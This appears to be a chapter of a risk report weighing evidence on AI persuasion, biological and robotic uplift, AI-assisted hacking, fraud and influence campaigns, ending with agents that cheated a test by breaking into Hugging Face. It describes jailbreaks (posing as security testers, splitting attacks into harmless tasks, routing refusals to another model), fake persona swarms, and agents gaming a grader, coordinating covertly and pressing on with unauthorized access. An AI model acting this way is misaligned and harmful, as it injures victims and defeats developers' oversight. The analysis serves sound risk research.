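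Getting people to act may be easier than changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to consider signing real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address on another website. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and packing the conversation with facts was the least effective of the eight strategies tested. The AI worked mainly on people who already agreed with the petition. An agitator with many sympathisers might therefore gain more from urging them to act than from arguing with opponents, although signing a petition is far easier than joining a riot.

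The argument from attention also depends on who is persuading, because a company with a popular chatbot does not have to interrupt people as a campaign does. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports a Pew survey from October 2026 in which 8% of American adults, or more than 20 million people, had used chatbots for information about that year's elections. It also describes a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users, 36% of whom asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of the conversations. If 20 million people each had one conversation with a chatbot that quietly favoured the same side, that side would gain about 140,000 votes under the assumptions used above. The weakness would be that everybody depends on a few suppliers, as it was with NotPetya and CrowdStrike.

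A propagandist could also use many AI accounts that pretend to be different people and support one another. Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues argued in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that such accounts could keep up an identity for months, join real communities and create a false impression of consensus. This is plausible because people often take their opinions from those around them.

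Experimental evidence that several AIs persuade people better than one is limited. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song and colleagues had volunteers discuss social issues with either one AI or several. Volunteers changed their opinions more when they talked with several, even when the content of the conversation was the same. But this was a small laboratory study, and the volunteers knew they were talking to machines.

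Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. A draft paper reported that the comments changed people's stated views three to six times as often as human comments did. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish. The experiment showed that AI personas can pass as people and win arguments, but it didn't test a coordinated group, because the accounts worked separately. The comparison with human comments also wasn't randomised, because human users choose which posts to answer.

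To find out whether AI can persuade large numbers of people, researchers would have to randomly assign whole towns to receive an AI campaign or not, then compare the official voting results. Until then, the best estimate is that an outside campaign would have a small effect and the owner of a popular chatbot could have a larger one.

### Can AI move one person a long way?

Average shifts of 10 or 20 points offer little reassurance to people guarding a laboratory or a bank's payment system, because an attacker may need to persuade only one person. In the first conspiracy experiment, the AI moved 7% of people by at least 40 points towards a theory they had been unsure about. If an attacker approached 20 employees and each had an independent 7% chance of giving in, there would be a 77% chance that at least one did.

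That calculation probably greatly exaggerates the danger. The participants risked nothing by changing an answer on a questionnaire, but an employee who lets a stranger into the payment system could lose their job. The participants had also chosen subjects they had no firm opinion on. And the employer could hear about any of the 20 attempts.

Some people expect AI to develop "super-persuasion", the ability to talk almost anybody into almost anything. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. He was right in the narrow sense that AI can now beat the best available humans at persuading a stranger in a text conversation. It is harder to judge whether AI will develop super-persuasion.

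Nobody has found a limit to how persuasive AI can become. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories almost twice as effectively as GPT-4o had, although the two models were tested on different people. The trials also leave out what may be the most powerful methods. Swindlers usually spend weeks building trust before they persuade victims to hand over their life savings, and an AI could do the same for as long as it took. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. An official who has received excellent advice from one system for a year, as in *AI 2027*, might trust it far more than any volunteer trusts a chatbot after ten minutes.

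However, greater skill at persuasion seems to bring only small gains. World-class debaters moved people only 3.6 points further than ordinary online workers did. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared once it had to write at their speed, and people's reading speed limits how much an AI can gain by writing faster. Ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. If those patterns continue, a much more intelligent AI would be a somewhat better persuader, and its influence would depend mainly on how many people talk to it and how much power they give it.

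These results all come from short conversations in which participants had little to lose, so they are weaker evidence about a long campaign against one person. A better test would give volunteers £200 to guard for a month, warn them that somebody will try to talk them out of it, and let them keep whatever is left. Each volunteer would be randomly assigned to face an AI, an experienced human negotiator or nobody. If the AI won the money from most people and the negotiators won it from only a few, without the AI writing more words, that would be strong evidence of super-persuasion. The evidence would be stronger still if the gap widened with each new model. If the AI did no better than the negotiators, companies could worry less about irresistible arguments, but an attacker could still use AI to target every employee with the skill of an experienced negotiator.

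## What experiments show about AI and physical or biological harm

A clerk can give away a password from a desk, but physical and biological attacks require materials, equipment and practical skill. AI by itself doesn't provide the materials or equipment. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed despite the cult's money and facilities.

Physical or biological harm is also harder to undo than most digital damage, and a pathogen, unlike a bomb, keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection. COVID-19 killed millions of people by spreading from person to person in this way.

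Researchers can't ethically test whether AI helps people start an epidemic, so they test safer parts of the process and have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the rest.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test so far, a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety filters were off, so the AI group should have met fewer refusals than ordinary users would.

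Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Only nine did, four with AI and five without.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
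| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The gap on the main measure is one person, so it isn't evidence that AI made people perform worse, and it is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

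AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. If AI had made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would still have appeared about 6% of the time. The evidence looks stronger among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because AI may have affected who kept attending. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but an early lead is counted several times, because anyone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones.

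After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. I read that range as meaning that AI probably helps somewhat but probably doesn't triple the chance of success.

A real attacker would find some things harder than the participants did, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But a real attacker could also ask other people for help, study at home and spend a year on the project. Some participants hardly used the AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed it a picture of their work.

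The models were also much weaker than today's. The newest ones came out in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors counted four launches of leading models during the trial and expressed a wish to see such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, roughly as much as developing a good written test, but it took four people more than a year. A repeat should be easier to interpret, because researchers now know how novices do without AI.

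### How a model can outscore virologists and still not help much

According to METR, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI also substantially helped novices with biological problems worked on a computer. The study compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest.

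These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial because the expert who writes a test question has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the details that matter and described them in the right terms. A novice in the lab may not notice until the next day that the cells are dying, and may then ask about the wrong thing. Novices are also bad at recognising wrong answers, which the models often gave on one of the core tasks.

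Some of the difficulty came from the manual and visual skills involved. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Trained biologists have fewer of these problems. They know what to ask, can spot a bad answer and already have the manual skills, so the trial offers little reassurance about them. METR calls for trials with teams of experts but warns that these will be much harder to run, partly because success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

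### Where developers think their models stand

Anthropic has tried something similar with its own models. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2.

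Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams worked on two research scenarios with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work that teams had done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

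If the graders are right, the model fits about three weeks of expert work into two days, but the resulting plan probably still wouldn't succeed. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody has said what score would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. An outside review by MCNAIR found that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended mainly on exercises with people rather than automated tests. Such exercises are slow, and Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November.

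The CB-1 rating need not conflict with the laboratory trial, because the models are a year newer and "could meaningfully help" is a lower bar than a measurable rise in the number of novices who finish. Anthropic also has good reason to act before it has proof, since effective safeguards take months to develop. The public version of the model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations that want fewer restrictions must apply for Mythos.

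### Redesigned proteins and the screening of DNA orders

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies use software to flag orders that match known hazards. AI tools for designing proteins pose a problem for this software because they can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but might still work the same way.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, worked with four DNA companies to test whether AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins could pass biosecurity screening. They used an AI program to generate more than 75,000 variants, and thousands passed, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The variants were only computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would have worked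 as proteins.

The researchers and the makers of the screening software then wrote a patch. In a second test, the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The remaining 3% matters less if companies investigate the orders they catch, because an attacker who keeps trying is likely to attract attention long before an order gets through. The attacker would still have to do the kind of laboratory work that most of Hong and colleagues' novices failed at.

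This repair went unusually well because researchers found the weakness before any known attacker did, and a handful of suppliers could fix it for all their customers. It will be harder to repeat when the protein doesn't resemble any known hazard. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised this problem when the study appeared. Software can compare a disguised protein with the original, but it would have to predict what an entirely new protein does.

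### Robots and drones

Robots could eventually do the physical work that AI now needs people for, and general-purpose models are quickly getting better at controlling them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Fable 5.2 also did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

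But simulations leave out complications such as a greasy cup or a bag left in a robot's way. *Embodied AI* (2025) reports that models trained in simulations have serious trouble adapting to the complexity of the physical world. A score of 65% in simulation could therefore greatly overstate how well a model would do in a real laboratory, where a dropped flask may end the experiment.

Investors evidently expect progress. According to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build models that turn an instruction such as "unload the truck" into movements, while dedicated funding to make these models safe is close to zero. Its writers were launching a group to work on the problem, so they had an interest in showing that it was neglected, but the gap would still be large even if they had greatly undercounted safety funding.

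Drones need much less dexterity than a laboratory robot, and armies already use AI in them. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites a Reuters report from November 2025 that both Ukrainian and Russian forces had deployed drones that use cameras and AI to lock onto targets. It also describes developers in Russia who used Claude to build software for a swarm of coordinated kamikaze drones. They had loaded the software onto real hardware for simulations by the time Anthropic banned their accounts. With AI, an attacker may need fewer skilled pilots, but in both cases people chose the aim and supplied the machines.

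An AI with no robots of its own could take over robots that other people have bought. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), examines what might happen if AI that could do any intellectual task a person can do were combined with millions of robots in homes, streets and warehouses. An attacker might then be "one software update or hack away" from controlling many of them at once. In the worst case the paper describes, a hostile state or an AI beyond human control uses robots and driverless vehicles to attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, endangering about a million people and disrupting a third of US container shipping.

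The harm a hijacked robot could do depends on its body. A robot vacuum cleaner might spy on a family, but a humanoid robot could do many of the things a human intruder could. Vermeer and colleagues therefore think general-purpose robots are riskier than specialised ones. They worry most about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run a highly capable AI on board.

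Their paper analyzes what could happen, and the AI and most of the robots in its worst case did not exist when they wrote it. The way the attack spreads is easier to believe, because a fleet of identical robots would depend on one supplier's updates, as the computers hit by NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure did. For that reason, a million robots from one maker could be more dangerous than two million from fifty makers.

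Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving each robot only the strength, speed and computing power its job requires, and allowing software updates only when it is plugged into an authorised charging station. The second measure would stop a stranger from hijacking a robot by radio, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had already corrupted the manufacturer's update. Limiting what robots can do is more dependable, because a robot without arms can't pick anything up, no matter who controls it. But it also makes robots less useful, and they found few, if any, restrictions without an economic cost. They want governments to start now, while designs are still cheap to change.

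### Work that an AI has to give to people

For now, an AI without a body has to hire, persuade or deceive people to do most physical work. Hiring them has become fairly easy. The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs, choose workers and pay them. Semafor reports that the site had more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

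AI agents hand out less of this work than the number of advertisements suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 of the site's paid tasks and found that 99 had arrived through channels meant for software, though some of those may be jobs that a person told a program to post. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. But Mehta and Deshkumar also found six kinds of abuse on the site, including credential fraud and impersonation, so some customers already wanted help with more than errands. The law is unprepared for this, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), because no legal system recognises an AI employer as a person.

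Making a biological weapon takes special skill, unlike delivering beer. An AI that hired novices for laboratory work would run into the difficulties that Hong and colleagues observed, although their trial isn't a perfect guide. Their participants decided when to ask for help and what to show the model, whereas an AI that watched through a camera and gave the orders might catch mistakes that a novice would miss.

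The AI could hire trained biologists instead, but they would be more likely to realize what they were making and refuse or call the police. Short conversations with AI can shift people's opinions on a policy by several points, but persuading a scientist to take part in mass murder would require a far larger change. The AI would do better with somebody who already wanted to cause harm, or with staff who had an ordinary reason to obey it. If a company had put an AI in charge of its laboratory, as governments put Agent-5 in charge of factories in *AI 2027*, technicians might follow its instructions because that was their job.

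## How people have used AI in attacks and influence campaigns

In most of the attacks seen so far, a person picks the target and an AI does much of the work. An AI that recruits its own laboratory staff is still hypothetical. The best-documented cases are break-ins to computer systems.

### A spying campaign with little human labour

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of the roughly 30 organisations it targeted.

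Claude was trained to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The operators got around this by telling it they worked for a cybersecurity company testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

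Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further in, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At that rate, one person could supervise about two dozen attacks at once.

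The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, which is weak evidence of who was in control. An AI that sends several requests a second will account for most of the activity even if a person makes every important decision. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Most of their tools were ordinary security programs that anyone can download. The AI reduced the human work needed to carry out familiar kinds of attack.

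### Students, activists and extortion gangs

Criminals had already begun to use AI in a similar way. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one had used Claude in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, although the criminal directed Claude more closely than the Chinese group did.

A year later the method had spread much further. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a security company. The group used teams of agents, in which one agent divided the work among the others. Some agents kept searching for flaws while the members were away, and one such search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group stole students' personal data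 from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used AI to attack European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist ran the AI on access keys stolen from other customers, who therefore paid for it. The activist stole details of party members and donors, then built a site where anybody could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. The activist also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the activist back in. This makes the case more worrying than the amount of data alone would, because backups are the main reason digital damage is often reversible.

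A Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malicious programs against security products and rewrite any that the products recognised. People linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The gang also said it could control the electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as the criminals' claim.

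None of these hackers used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, so weaker models were evidently good enough for these attacks. The hackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so how automated an attack is doesn't reliably indicate how much damage it does.

### Mexico's government agencies

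Hackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into a series of Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that they took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so 195 million can't be the number of living people affected. The Straits Times gives a later total of about 400 million records of all kinds.

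Accounts also differ on how many attackers and agencies were involved. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group that breached nine agencies, while Claims Journal's first account describes a single unknown user. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* counts six government bodies, but only for the period from December 27 to January 4.

The attackers left a server exposed, and Trend Micro, a security company, found their conversations with Claude on it, which leaves little doubt that AI took part. Claude often refused when the attackers mentioned that the target was a government body, but they kept rephrasing the request as an authorised security test until it agreed. They also supervised Claude and interrupted when it took the wrong approach.

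Trend Micro found that some victims' networks withstood the attack because the AI found no way to move beyond the first computer, which it attributes to strong security settings. Unit 42, the research team of another security company, describes an even less impressive break-in at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026. The attackers repeatedly failed to copy the files that contain passwords, and apparently had an AI write one workaround after another until one worked.

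### The bank and payment-card thefts of autumn 2026

Several cases that sounded larger followed in September and October. There is good evidence that AI played a part in all of them, but weaker evidence of how much damage it did.

The clearest case comes from South Korea, where attacks affected Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank, among others. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, researchers found the attacker's configuration files and records of AI sessions in open folders on the internet. The attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese hacking tool that runs on AI models, mainly with a model from DeepSeek. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also appears in the records, but in some sessions it ran models from Zhipu AI and xAI, so a headline that names Claude Code doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker used Claude models for the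 hacking.

The link between this attacker and each bank is less certain because it rests partly on overlapping internet addresses. Nobody has confirmed how many organisations lost data. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that the leak exposed the credit information of at least 25,000 Shinhan customers. Big Technology describes the alleged hacker as a 26-year-old. In one session, somebody asked the AI for a résumé presenting the campaign's results.

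In another case, a Chinese-speaking hacker accessed the data of more than 600,000 payment cards in five days, according to Sada El-Balad's *مخترق صيني يستخدم وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي لاختراق أكثر من 100 شركة*. The security company Gambit, which discovered the campaign, estimated that it cost about $8,000.

The case with the most targets involves CyberCartel, a gang that used Claude, Grok and the Chinese model Kimi against more than 400 banks, payment apps and other financial targets in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* warns that the gang may not have breached them all. Straiker, the security start-up that discovered the campaign, did not publish the victims' names or a figure for stolen money. It found a database of 4,493 records, only about eleven per target, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México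 que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). Journalists at The Information checked stolen records from one institution.

It is also hard to tell how much CyberCartel needed the AI. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* explains that when Claude or another model refused a request, the gang's system passed it to Kimi. If Kimi refused too, the system ran attack code the gang had prepared earlier. Some of the thefts might have happened without AI.

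| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| Chinese-speaking group with two students, 2026 | About 50 | At least 3 |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | 42 | At least 14 |
| Payment-card theft, September 2026 | Up to 100 | At least 30 websites |
| CyberCartel, 2026 | More than 400 | No figure published |

Most of the known targets apparently kept the attackers out, but this is less reassuring because each attempt costs so little. The card thief spent roughly $80 per organisation, so even at a 5% success rate, each break-in would have cost only about $1,600.

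Security workers call the month "Black October", according to Big Technology, because AI found software flaws faster than many companies could patch them. The name refers to those flaws rather than to a wave of successful attacks, and the hacks had not yet brought down any cornerstone institution.

### Whether AI has increased cyber-extortion

If AI makes attacks cheaper, there should be more of them. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which draws on a Financial Times analysis, reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber-extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025. The company found about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of 10,000 a year.

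However, Orange Cyberdefense's counts show that the yearly number of cases had already reached 4,478 by 2024, so about half of the rise to 2025 came before Anthropic's first reports of criminals using AI to run break-ins. Cases in 2026 are on pace to exceed the 2025 total by about 40%. AI may help explain this increase, but the largest annual increase, 89%, came in 2023, without AI agents.

As cases rose to 7,100 a year, the number of active gangs rose from 33 to 114. The average gang went from about 45 cases a year to 62, so most of the growth came from an increase in the number of gangs. If AI had mainly made existing gangs faster, the average should have risen more. AI may instead have helped new gangs start, but so did a market in ready-made criminal services, which Orange lists as one cause of the increase. The counts come from websites where gangs name their victims, so they probably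 miss many victims who paid quickly.

Charl van der Walt, who leads the company's security research, said that none of the incidents his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. This is important evidence against the most dramatic accounts, but AI could still have done nearly all of the work in every extortion case. The 2025 espionage campaign wouldn't count as fully automated either, since people approved its main steps.

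Many criminals use AI in simpler ways. *Elastic finds AI-assisted banking fraud ring in Mexico* (Tarre, 2026) describes a gang that apparently had a language model write much of its malware, then cheated bank customers over the phone. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by Adevărul, says attackers rarely bother with zero-days because they can get in for free by tricking someone into giving up a password.

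### Influence campaigns with few readers

Propagandists have used AI since at least 2024, when OpenAI first uncovered operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, according to The Straits Times. They have produced a lot of material, but there is much less evidence that people read it.

Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes nine operations. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a campaign spreads. A campaign at level one stays within one community on one platform. One operation was at level one, three were at level two, three at level three and one at level four.

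A French advertising agency's campaign was typical of the lower levels. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, but few real people responded. A company in Istanbul built a system for Malaysian politics with about a thousand fake accounts. Someone asked it to add a million fake views to the prime minister's account, which might make him look popular but wouldn't show his message to any voters.

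In the level-four campaign, a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to write pro-Russian material that the campaign's radio station broadcast every day. Workers for Russian state media also used Claude to prepare articles and television captions, and at least one item went on air. These propagandists reached people because their outlets already had audiences. AI makes propaganda easier to write but doesn't provide an audience, which fits the evidence from persuasion trials that attention is the main limit.

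The ratings may be low partly because Anthropic often detects operations while they are being set up and bans the accounts before they find an audience. Once material is online, Anthropic has to rely on other companies and outside researchers to learn what happened. A propagandist using an open-weight model would escape this early detection, so such campaigns may be able to achieve more than those in the nine cases did.

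The scale is also a poor measure of operations aimed at a few people. Supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 messages by a real activist and then hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. In another case, an operator working for Chinese interests used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters there. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. Neither operation needed a mass audience, and a single recruited informer could do serious harm.

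### Fraud and impersonation

AI can also give swindlers a large audience. A studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked with at least 25,000 real users, who had to pay to continue the conversation. Hired workers made the video calls that Claude couldn't. Anthropic found that in some conversations, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress and Claude stayed in character.

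In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals had faked the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Total losses from AI-aided impersonation are hard to establish because victims often can't tell whether a computer produced the voice they heard, and swindlers were impersonating relatives and bosses long before AI could help them.

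Impostors have also used faked voices to target voters. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of people received a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Biden won the primary anyway, and the American telecoms regulator later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million.

### Weapons and disease

Documented uses of AI in physical attacks are rarer. Las Vegas police said a man who blew up a Tesla truck outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He shot himself just before the blast, which caused minor injuries to seven other people. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available online, so ChatGPT probably helped him only a little.

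A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write software for steering rockets and missiles, hiding their purpose by spreading the work over many sessions. They test-fired one guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours they were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned them, but by then they had built simulation software that didn't depend on Claude.

In the most alarming biological case, a researcher spent weeks using Anthropic's old, weak models to plan experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals, because filters blocked such work on its better models. The weaker models mostly helped with data analysis and study design. It isn't clear that this was misuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant harm, and the experiments could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, though they could also produce a virus that escapes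 from the laboratory by accident.

### The attacks that nobody reports

Much of this evidence comes from AI developers, each of which sees only the use of its own models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but that total excludes any misuse it didn't detect. A rise in bans could mean more crime or better detection. Developers also can't see what attackers do with open-weight models on private computers.

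Careless attackers are also easier to study. Researchers learned about the Mexican and South Korean campaigns because the hackers left files open to the internet, and Unit 42 argues that such mistakes are the most reliable way to track inexperienced hackers who use AI. A skilled group using the same models would leave less evidence. Its victims may never discover the attack, and a bank that does has good reason not to disclose it. The most successful spying operations are therefore the least likely to be counted.

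Other biases exaggerate the danger. Developers publish their most striking cases. The security companies that report AI attacks also sell protection against them, so they have less reason to publicise a gang that tried AI and gave up on it.

With those reservations, misuse of AI has so far done the most documented harm in the digital domain, mainly through irreversible data thefts. None of these break-ins caused disruption on the scale of NotPetya or the attack on Change Healthcare. Covert influence campaigns have mostly reached few people, while fraud has cost some victims a lot of money. War is the main uncertainty in this ranking, because it is hard to say how many of the people killed by AI-guided drones in Ukraine would otherwise have lived.

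Digital thieves often rely on human error. ShinyHunters' associates tricked employees by phone and email. In one of the Brazilian break-ins that Unit 42 studied, the hackers apparently got in because somebody opened what looked like a job applicant's résumé.

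## How AI systems have caused harm that nobody intended

A person decided to do harm in those attacks, but AI systems have also broken into computers, misled people and perhaps contributed to deaths when nobody wanted them to. An AI's mistake does damage only when circumstances allow it, such as when a password is exposed or an officer has no time to check a report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

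In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but some agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Over several days, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models and data for other developers.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. These figures are approximate, partly because the investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand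 very long records.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test included 198 exercises that no model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises, but they expected the marking program to check their method as well. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it. Hundreds of agents took part in the break-in, although OpenAI's version of the program didn't check the method.

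Some of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. One stopped to consider whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face was vulnerable in ordinary ways, as users had exposed their passwords on the internet and its software contained zero-days. Supervision at OpenAI was poor. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know the board existed, and testing resumed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced that an AI had attacked it, OpenAI contacted the company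 as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. Its staff first tried to analyse records of the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of attack code. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

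### Tests and errands that reached real websites

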